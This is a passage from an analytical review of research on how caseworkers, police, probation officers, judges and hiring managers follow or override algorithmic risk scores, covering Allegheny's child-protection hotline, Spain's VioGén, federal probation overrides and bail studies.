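A rating made before the screener sees the score would not reveal this kind of change. She could rate the boy's risk at 2 out of 3, see the score, still think that 2 was right, and screen him in because the score has made her think mainly about risk. The agency would also need her provisional decision to detect that.

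### One score, two defendants

Judges with sentencing experience showed a related shift. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), sent each of 340 US judges one of four versions of an invented case and asked them to choose a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information.

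The same information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one. The pattern held after controlling for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

One explanation, from Skeem and colleagues, is that poverty makes a defendant seem less culpable to a judge thinking about blame for a past crime, but can look like a risk factor to a judge thinking about future crime. A risk assessment may shift a judge's attention from blame to risk, and so turn poverty from a reason for leniency into a reason for prison.

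This goes further than Green and Chen's result, because here the score seems to have changed how people interpreted another piece of evidence. Averaging across the two kinds of defendant would have hidden at least part of this effect, because the increase and the decrease would have offset each other.

The explanation is less certain than the result, because the experiment did not measure what judges were thinking about. The result itself needs to be repeated with other cases, since each version of the case went to only about 85 judges, all four versions were based on one invented crime, and Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected no such interaction. If it holds, it could matter a great deal at a hotline, where many reports describe poverty. A screener who is thinking about help might take the boy's dirty clothes as a sign that the family needs a washing machine, while one who has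 just seen a score of 18 might take them as a sign that the family is in decline.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Reviewers can pass on a tool's bias either by following the tool or by weighing candidates differently, so an experiment with a biased tool tests both routes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular racial group. The participants were not making real hires, and the experimenters had matched the résumés for quality.

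Without AI, people chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. With a biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, also cites this result as a warning for employers. Some people were still open to this influence even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the chance of choosing candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about status by 13 per cent.

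The 90 per cent figure probably overstates what would happen with unequal candidates. When two résumés are equally good, the reviewer sees no disadvantage in accepting the recommendation, and almost any hint could settle the choice. Borderline referrals at a hotline also lack a clearly better option, though, and they are the cases where a score can most easily change the outcome.

Professionals did no better at spotting a biased system. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

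The fair system reduced gender bias in people's choices, but their own biases still affected what they chose. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested that people need guidance on when to override the AI system.

An individual override is a poor defence against this kind of error because a loan officer sees one applicant at a time, and a slightly low rating for one woman looks like an ordinary judgement call. The bias is visible only across hundreds of decisions. A screener who rates every family independently would face the same problem, so an agency that wants to find bias in its scores has to audit them in bulk.

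### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. It measured the differences using Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
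| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as screening does. Creative tasks such as writing looked more promising. The participants were a mix of professionals and laypeople, mostly working on test cases.

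The last two rows suggest that the final choice should rest with whichever is more accurate, the person or the tool. People who are more accurate than the tool can often tell when to take its advice, while people who are less accurate override it in the wrong places. The workers with COMPAS scores did this, and their decisions were right 51 per cent of the time when the tool alone was right 65 per cent of the time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

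Trials published after the experiments in this meta-analysis fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 US doctors diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In Everett and colleagues' later trial, doctors used a workflow that compared their reasoning with their model's, and they came much closer to its score. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise suggests, from recent trials, that doctors may benefit more when they are trained in AI or work with it collaboratively.

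These comparisons require people and AI to attempt the same task. At a hotline, the score predicts removal while the screener decides whether to investigate, so the averages above may not apply there.

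## Records from child protection hotlines before and after a tool arrived

Hotline records show what staff did with real referrals once they had a score, under their normal workload and with families at stake. But most counties did not randomise which referrals got a score, so analysts need another comparison. One option is decisions from before the tool arrived, but these mislead if anything else changed at about the same time. At the end of 2014, for example, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. Other options are referrals that the tool could not affect, or an accident that gave some staff a wrong score or none. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem by randomising access to a score in a trial of 4,681 cases, but Allegheny gave its tool to the whole hotline at once.

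### How often Allegheny's staff followed the score

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) looked at 11,157 referrals that the hotline handled after August 2016. Screeners entered their own ratings before seeing the tool's score, and their decisions followed those ratings more closely than the score. Staff screened in more than a quarter of referrals at every score, including the lowest. Version 1 of the tool flagged referrals with a placement score of 18 or more as "mandatory screen-ins". Supervisors overrode nearly one in four of these flags, some supervisors more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that staff were not automatically following the tool.

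The closer match between decisions and ratings is weaker evidence that screeners judged independently of the score than it seems. Ratings and decisions both reflect the current allegation, which the first model did not use, so they would tend to match even if screeners took the score seriously. Screeners may also decide before they rate a referral, then choose ratings that fit.

The concurrence rate is the share of flagged referrals that staff send for investigation. Chouldechova and colleagues found a rate of a little over three-quarters, while De-Arteaga and colleagues found 66 per cent, and the county's own count by child was also below two-thirds. Part of the difference may arise because Chouldechova and colleagues included referrals about families whose cases were already open, which required no decision, while De-Arteaga and colleagues left these out. If a quarter of flagged referrals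 concerned such families, an override rate of 34 per cent among the rest would appear as about 25 per cent of all flagged referrals.

A concurrence rate alone doesn't show how many decisions the flag changed. To estimate that, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the model to identify referrals from before August 2016 that it would have flagged. Staff had screened in 58 per cent of these without any score, and they screened in 71 per cent of comparable referrals after the tool arrived. If nothing else changed, the tool led staff to investigate a net increase of about 13 in every 100 such referrals, or 31 per cent of the 42 they would otherwise have closed.

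In a later version of the paper, with a different sample, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar rise, from 65 to 77 per cent. For referrals that did not qualify for the flag, the rate fell from 61 to 49 per cent. The county can only investigate as many families as its staff can handle, so the tool mostly changed which families got a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared 2015 with the first half of 2016, before the tool existed, and found no such shift, which makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation.

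The new mix of investigations seems to have been better. The share that ended with the county offering services rose from 14 to 17 per cent, and the share that led it to reopen an old case rose from 11 to 16 per cent. An independent evaluation for the county, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), followed the hotline for 17 months after the launch and compared the results with the earlier trend. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation had limited power to detect effects, but suggested that screen-in decisions became more accurate, particularly for White children.

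### The software fault

For its first two and a half years, the Allegheny tool often calculated scores from faulty data. When a screener ran it, the tool looked up the family's records, and some of these lookups wrongly returned a zero. The tool could count a mother with three past jail stays as having none. The screener could open the same records and see the correct entries, but did not know that anything was wrong with the score. The fault ended in February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

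No agency could ethically show its staff wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff responded to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each score from corrected data and compared it with the score the screener had seen. Some differences had other causes. For example, staff might have changed who was listed as the alleged perpetrator after the first call. A "correct" score here also means only that the model used the right data, and it could still be a poor prediction.

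The later version of the paper covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. Its counts imply that 22 per cent of the scores shown on screen were correct, 53 per cent were too low and 24 per cent were too high. Most errors were small, with only about one case in ten off by more than five points, but even a small error could remove a flag.

| | Flag appeared | No flag appeared |
|---|---|---|
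| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

Fewer than a third of the referrals that should have carried the flag had it. In 223 of the referrals missing it, the screener saw the right score but no flag. This could happen because the score on screen could come from the model that predicted new referrals, while the flag depended only on the model that predicted placement.

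Staff did not simply follow the tool, as they treated referrals with the same displayed score differently. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their extra caution seems to have been justified. Among the referrals they investigated, the county offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

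Staff also seem to have corrected for missing flags. When a referral should have carried a flag, they screened it in at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. In the Nottingham mammography pilot, by contrast, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the tool had missed than they did when working without it. A screener who sees a low score may still find a reason to worry in the caller's account or the family's files.

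The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. In the first version of the paper, staff screened in 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those where the flag was wrong, so they followed wrong flags nine percentage points less often than flags overall. The later version shows that only 41 referrals carried a wrong flag, which gives the 57 per cent figure a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

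After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the odds of staff screening in a wrongly flagged referral were about 2.4 times those for a similar referral without a flag. This result fell short of their strict threshold for significance. The county was also less likely to offer services to these families after investigating, which suggests that some of the visits were unnecessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues see a possible sign of automation bias, but only in cases where closing the referral needed a supervisor's approval. Screeners who doubted the flag but did not want to ask for approval would have left the same record, so the result may reflect reluctance to override rather than misplaced trust.

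### Whether screeners spotted the errors

The fault shows that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not that they noticed when it was wrong. Suppose the fault hides the sister's old file and the mother's jail stay, so the hungry seven-year-old scores 9 instead of 18. Three screeners read the files and screen the boy in. The first realises that 9 is far too low for this family, the second does not consider the score, and the third gives it little weight. The county's data would show the same decision for all three, although only the first spotted the error.

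Even before the tool existed, screen-in rates rose closely in line with the score that the model would have given (a correlation of 0.90). Staff who ignored the score would therefore have produced much of the pattern that De-Arteaga and colleagues found. But staff decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they can't all have ignored it. Staff most likely gave the score some weight and kept using the evidence they had always used.

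The errors were not random either. Among families with the same correct score, those whose scores came out too low were much more likely to need services once an investigator visited. Their needs were probably greater than even the correct score indicated, which gave staff good reason to screen them in more often. A missing flag could therefore have lowered the screening-in rate while the families' greater need raised it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. One estimate in the later version fits this account. After adjusting for scores that were too low, the odds of screening in were about 20 per cent lower when a flag was missing.

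Screeners could check these scores against the files, which held the correct entries. But a model can also be wrong when its data are perfect, because a family differs from most similar ones, and the files may then offer no clue. The fault is therefore weak evidence of how well staff handle errors of that kind.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that some features of the hotline may have helped. Staff kept full access to the records, and many had learned to read them before there was a score. The tool also did not explain its scores. If it had listed the facts it used, a screener might have noticed a zero that should have been a three, or she might have trusted the list and not checked the files.

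### Senior and junior screeners

If experience from before the tool helped staff avoid being misled by wrong scores, the hotline would lose that protection as those staff left. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for signs that experience had this effect in referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They counted screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, and as junior if they had started after it arrived and handled at least 300. They compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar characteristics, and adjusted for differences between supervisors.

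Senior screeners were far more likely to send a referral for investigation, while junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. Junior screeners may have been deferring to the score, since people who have never done the job without one have less experience to weigh against it. But if a senior screener investigates most referrals regardless of score, her decisions will also be only weakly linked to the score, even if she reads it carefully every time. We also can't tell from this difference which group was right.

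Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. This is mildly encouraging about the junior staff, although the study could have missed a real difference. If screeners who learned the job with a score do defer to it more, a hotline's decisions will follow the score more closely as staff who started before the tool leave, even if the tool and the rules stay the same. An analyst comparing the years before and after the launch would count that change as part of the tool's effect.

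### The racial gap and the high-risk default

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether the tool changed the gap between how often staff investigated Black and White children. They used 79,725 general protective services referrals, the class that staff may close, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved a White child. After the tool arrived, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or nearly a third. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points.

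Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, which score 18 to 20 on the latest version of the model. Among these, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then widened again, but the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted.

This method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. If a separate effort to treat families more equally began at about the same time, its effect would look like the tool's. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not check this directly for screening decisions, but they could for removals from home, because the law requires the county to investigate every child protective services referral, whatever its score. Compared with those referrals, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate is less certain and is not statistically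 significant by the usual standard.

Investigators never see the score, so the tool can affect removals mainly by changing which families they visit. Rittenhouse and colleagues defined a missed case as a referral that staff closed but that was followed by a child's removal within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of referrals for White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent for Black children. The larger proportional fall for White children suggests that staff began to investigate high-risk White families they would previously have passed over. This change can close a gap between Black and White families without sparing any Black family an investigation.

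De-Arteaga and colleagues, in their later version, found no change in the racial gap. Staff screened in 68 per cent of referrals with a Black child and 59 per cent of the others before the tool, and 62 and 53 per cent after it, so the gap was nine points both times. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had less than a third as many referrals, followed them only to the end of 2017, and produced an estimate too imprecise to rule out a fall of three points. They also calculated that selecting the same number of referrals by score alone would have produced a gap of 15 points. Staff discretion therefore kept the gap smaller than it would have been under the score alone, even if the tool also helped staff reduce the gap from its earlier level.

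Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the default in the high-risk protocol, and warn that a tool without one may have different effects. Chouldechova and colleagues' data offer some support, because the share of referrals that staff closed dropped sharply at a score of 18. One extra point adds little to a child's predicted risk, so the sudden drop suggests that the flag itself influenced staff decisions.

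The software fault makes this explanation harder to accept in full. It lasted for about 30 of the 38 post-launch months that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. Until at least the end of 2017, most referrals that qualified for the flag never carried it, and staff screened them in about as often as those that did. Rittenhouse and colleagues set the fault aside on the grounds that it affected only a small fraction of referrals and that they used recalculated scores. The first reason seems inconsistent with De-Arteaga and colleagues' counts. The second doesn't resolve the problem, because recalculating a score puts the referral in the right risk group, but the screener still decided without seeing the flag. The default probably mattered, but the score on the screen, the training or a new habit of looking at family history may also have had an effect.

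Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county on other projects and their interests in a data analytics company. Both also worked on the 2018 study of override rates with Chouldechova, who contributed to the study of the fault as well. Other researchers can ask the county for the data, and an analysis by people with no stake in the tool would considerably increase confidence in the findings.

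### A county that could show scores only in the morning

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a tool without a default in a large, unnamed county in the western United States. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met for an hour to decide on up to four referrals. From December 2021, the supervisor could open a score from 1 to 20, shown with a colour and a label from "very low" to "very high". Because of a technical limit in the county's computer system, the score was available to morning teams but not to afternoon teams.

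This looks like a natural experiment. The simplest way to use it is to see whether the difference between morning and afternoon teams changed when the tool arrived:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{morning} - \text{afternoon})_{\text{after}} - (\text{morning} - \text{afternoon})_{\text{before}}$$

After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a difference of 11 points. The difference before the launch is unknown, because Haim and Vaithianathan could not trust the times recorded in the older data and so could not tell which referrals had gone to a morning team. If it was also 11 points, the tool had no effect on screening, but if it was 15, the tool lowered the rate by 4 points.

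Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method in the abstract as this before-and-after comparison, known as difference-in-differences, but write in their discussion of limitations that the missing times made the comparison impossible. Their estimates instead adjust for the supervisor, the date, the allegation and other details, and rely on morning and afternoon referrals being otherwise alike. The average score was 11 in both the morning and the afternoon, but the afternoon teams had larger shares of children in the "very low" group (30 per cent, compared with 27 in the morning) and the "very high" group (18 per cent, compared with 16).

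The data contain about 130,000 records, one for each child on each referral, but the main regressions use either about 22,800 or 6,845 of them.

The draft contradicts itself about low-risk referrals. In the abstract and the discussion, the tool reduces the share that teams screen in. In the results, a sentence attributes the overall effect to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals". The regression tables settle the matter in favour of a reduction. Adding up the estimates from the fullest models gives these changes in the screen-in rate, in percentage points:

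| Risk label | Score available to the team | Team used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Whether the score was available is a better guide to the tool's effect than whether supervisors opened it, because they chose when to open it and may have done so for unusual cases. Measured by availability, the reductions at the lower end are small, and the one for "very low" could be due to chance. With the score available, teams also became more likely to screen in "high" referrals relative to "very low" ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Haim and Vaithianathan report no effect on higher-risk referrals.

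The study's other main finding is that the tool moved lower-risk families from formal investigations to a less intrusive assessment, but this depends heavily on the statistical model. Before any adjustment for supervisors, dates or case details, the share of "low" referrals sent to a formal investigation was 16 percentage points lower in teams that used the score, and the share sent to the lighter assessment was 2 points higher. In the fullest model, the share sent to a formal investigation was 1 point lower and the share sent to the lighter assessment was 8 points lower, so the remaining difference is mostly a fall in lighter assessments.

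Haim and Vaithianathan also examined decisions at the thresholds where the colour and label changed. Families just above and just below a threshold have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in decisions there would come from the label. Most thresholds made no difference. Moving from "high" to "very high", which turned the display from orange to red, was associated with more screen-ins and more formal investigations. But moving from "very low" to "low" was associated with fewer screen-ins, which makes little sense as a response to a warning, so some of these jumps may be noise.

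Any effect the tool had was strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams opened the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned what they could from the score, or may have looked at it without changing their decisions. The score may also have become less accurate. They see a dilemma for agencies, since staff may come to disregard a score that is only information, while a stronger rule reduces their discretion. One remedy they propose is to send high-scoring referrals to an investigator by default unless the team gives reasons for closing them, much as Allegheny does. Allegheny's lasting change among high-risk referrals fits that advice, but the two counties differ in many other ways, so the default may not be the reason.

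## Overrides in courts, probation, policing and hiring

Haim and Vaithianathan's idea of a default that staff can override only by giving reasons is already routine outside child protection. Kentucky judges, US probation officers and Spanish police all start from an algorithm's rating, which stands unless someone changes it. Their records contain tens of thousands of overrides, most of them on the side of caution.

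### Ways to limit an override

An agency can require a supervisor to approve an override, as US federal probation offices do for every change of risk level. It can also ask for a written reason, cap how far an override may move the result, or allow overrides in one direction only, as the Spanish police do.

Approval requirements, written reasons, caps and one-way rules can all block good overrides along with bad ones. A cap stops large corrections, which matter most when the data behind a score are badly wrong. A one-way rule stops every correction of one kind of error, however good the evidence.

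Developers of risk tools have also suggested limiting how often staff override them. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) mentions proposed ceilings of 10 per cent of assessments and of 2 to 3 per cent. A ceiling is easy to check and limits how much good or harm overrides can do, but a low rate doesn't show whether enough of them are right for overriding to help.

### VioGén: officers may raise a rating but not lower it

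Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the couple and the incident, and the system turns the answers into a rating. Each rating brings compulsory protection measures.

The current rule is in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025. The design is tool-first, so the officer sees the system's rating of low, medium, high or extreme before deciding whether to change it. She may raise the rating if she thinks the victim's protection requires it because of signs that the form's indicators do not capture, but she may not lower it.

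The one-way rule and Allegheny's lighter rule for investigating low-risk referrals both make sense, because one of the two mistakes does more harm than the other. The condition about signs outside the form is also sensible, because it discourages officers from counting the same fact twice.

Spanish police officers rarely override VioGén's automatic rating. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that they keep it in 95 per cent of cases, citing a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas concludes that officers are delegating the decision to the system.

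Officers may be deferring to the algorithm, but the fact that they keep 95 per cent of its ratings doesn't prove it. The officer fills in the form, so her own reading of the case has already shaped the rating. An officer who thinks a rating is too high also counts as having kept it, because she has no way to lower it. Without a record of the level she would have chosen before seeing the rating, nobody can tell how much of the 95 per cent is agreement and how much is deference.

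A missed override can be fatal. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, of Madrid, at low risk. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. In 55 of 98 homicides the investigation mentions, the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

The ratings still have some value. About 85 per cent of the more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024 were rated as little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the mix was similar when the women died, the other 15 per cent of cases accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, even though those women received more protection. But the remaining 55 deaths, more than half, were among women rated at little risk, who could have received extra help if an officer had raised the rating.

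Officers also have a practical reason to leave a rating unchanged, because a higher level means more work for the police and an earlier reassessment, within seven days at the high level compared with 60 or 90 at the low level. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic added to their workload.

### Probation officers mostly override upwards

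US federal probation officers may raise or lower a person's risk rating. They use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to score each person on 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total score places the person at one of four risk levels, and that level guides how closely the officer supervises them.

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes the policy on overriding an offender's risk level. An officer may do so for a listed reason, such as a sexual offence or severe mental illness, or at their own discretion with a full written justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds of override, which are meant to be rare.

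In the larger 2020 study, which covered 259,571 people, officers overrode 10.6 per cent of ratings. Fewer than one in a hundred of these overrides lowered the level, so a ban like Spain's on lowering ratings would have changed almost nothing. Officers moved down only 33 of the roughly 22,000 people who began at the highest level.

Overriding one rating in ten can substantially change a caseload. In the 2016 study of 58,524 assessments, overrides doubled the share of people at the highest level, from 5.7 to 11.4 per cent. Much of the rise came from people convicted of sexual offences, whose ratings officers overrode 77 per cent of the time because policy recommended starting them at the highest level while officers reviewed the case. The courts later changed that policy, after research found that the PCRA predicted reoffending in this group and that many of its members were rearrested less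 often than other people under supervision.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether overrides improved prediction by comparing how well the risk levels before and after an override separated people who were rearrested within two years from those who were not. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

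| Reason for override | People | AUC of original level | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other listed policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The collapse in the first row was nearly inevitable, because officers put 93 per cent of these people at the highest level and the level could hardly distinguish between them. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of judgement. In the row for those overrides, people whom the tool had rated low had a rearrest rate of 7.4 per cent, and those it had rated low/moderate had a rate of 20.6 per cent. After the overrides, the low/moderate group had a rate of 7.6 per cent and consisted mostly of people whom officers had moved up from low.

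Supervision makes it harder to tell whether an override was correct. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a man with a low rating has a 14 per cent chance of rearrest. She moves him up a level, and the closer supervision cuts his chance to 7 per cent. The records would look the same if his risk had been 7 per cent all along and she had been wrong. Cohen and colleagues discount the possibility that supervision reduced rearrests because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures cover the same people, so they would match whatever effect supervision had.

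The 2016 study has better evidence. It found that when officers changed people's level, those people were rearrested at about the same rate as others at their original level. The officers may have spotted extra risk that closer supervision then cancelled almost exactly, but that would be quite a coincidence.

The officers' written reasons suggest what went wrong. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things that the PCRA already measures, including drug use and criminal history. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. Other reasons were not about risk. In 8.9 per cent of the overrides whose reasons Cohen and colleagues could classify, the officer mentioned that the person was under location monitoring, which means more work for the officer whatever the person's risk of reoffending. Such an override looks like a bad prediction in the table,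 although the officer may not have meant it as a prediction.

Policy required a supervisor to review all of these requests, so approval and a written reason did not filter out double counting. To catch double counting, the supervisor would have to compare each reason with the list of factors the tool has already used.

### The same pattern in other risk tools

Cohen and colleagues also summarise research on other tools, chiefly the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which Canadian probation and prison services use. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) and Guay and Parent (2018) studied adults. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied a youth version, and McCafferty (2015) studied a youth tool in Ohio.

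| Study | People | Share overridden | Direction | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 adults | 35% for sexual offences, 15% for others | Up about nine times as often as down | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 adults | 6.5% | 93 up, 144 down | Worse among those overridden |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 young people | 74% for sexual offences, 42% for others | All up | Worse |
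| McCafferty | 11,008 young people | 7% | Not stated in the summary | Slightly worse, could be chance |

In Guay and Parent's study, staff lowered more ratings than they raised, and prediction still got worse. Excessive caution therefore can't fully explain why overrides make prediction worse, although only 237 people in the study had an override.

Many of these researchers have a stake in the tools. Wormith co-authored the LS/CMI, and Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) used records of 40,539 people in Ontario for *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. MHS, which publishes the LS/CMI, cites that study in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* as evidence that discretion makes ratings less valid. The agreement between studies is impressive, but more of the studies should come from people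 who had no part in designing the ratings.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

People on probation live in the community, so researchers can see who is rearrested at every risk level. Bail decisions are harder to study. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court or committed a crime, and comparing only released defendants leaves out the people judges thought most dangerous.

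In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. Release without money bail became the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for setting money bail instead. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been offered immediate release without money bail, but judges granted it to 29 per cent.

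The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Stevenson deals with the missing outcomes by comparing results across all defendants, detained or not, before and after the law. This is a sound way to measure the law's overall effect, but it can't show which overrides were right.

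Kentucky's judges and Spain's police could both override towards caution, but they used that power very differently. A likely reason is how a mistake affects the person who makes it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the press may report it, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have behaved well if released. Setting money bail also takes a judge little effort, whereas a Spanish officer who raises a rating creates work for the police. Allegheny's supervisors often overrode a default that favoured caution, perhaps because the county could investigate only a limited number of families.

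Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the new, lenient default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Judges in counties with larger white populations also responded more to the default. Both patterns widened the racial gap in bail decisions.

Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. The two results may be compatible, since part of Albright's gap comes from differences between counties, and the first bail decision does not determine who stays in jail. Albright's comparison of decisions doesn't need data on what defendants did next, but without such data it can't rule out that judges were responding to real differences between cases that the score missed. A consistent difference by race is still good reason for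 suspicion.

In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when sentencing some people for non-violent felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The study compares whole groups of defendants, with and without the tool, so its results do not depend on guessing what any one prisoner would have done if free.

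The result was disappointing partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose youth raises their predicted risk. These departures were mistakes as predictions, but courts have long treated young people as less to blame for what they do, and a judge who is lenient for that reason isn't making a prediction. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have overstated how badly judges predict by counting such differences in aims as errors.

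### The judges who beat the algorithm

Averages can also hide differences in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, assessed bail judges individually and found that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

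The study relies on courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose one judge releases 700 of her 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them miss court or commit a crime. To judge her overrides, the researchers need to know how many of the 700 defendants with the lowest scores would have missed court or committed a crime if released. She detained some of those people, so their outcomes are missing, but more lenient judges released similar defendants. The researchers use those defendants' outcomes and extend the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone.

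Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same number of releases also avoids mistaking strictness for skill. A judge who detains nearly everyone will see few crimes by the people she releases, but so would the algorithm if it released so few. The method's main weakness is that it relies on extending the trend, which matters most for defendants whom hardly any judge releases.

The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. This fits the theory that an override helps when it adds something missing from the score. A court could in principle give the right to override only to judges who use it well, but identifying them would take a great many randomly assigned cases, so a small hotline would be very unlikely to manage it.

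### Managers who hire against the test

Employers have the same problem with missing outcomes, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began using a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could hire whomever they liked. People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed in the job about 15 per cent longer.

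The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If the exceptions had been based on useful information from interviews, these managers should have ended up with better staff.

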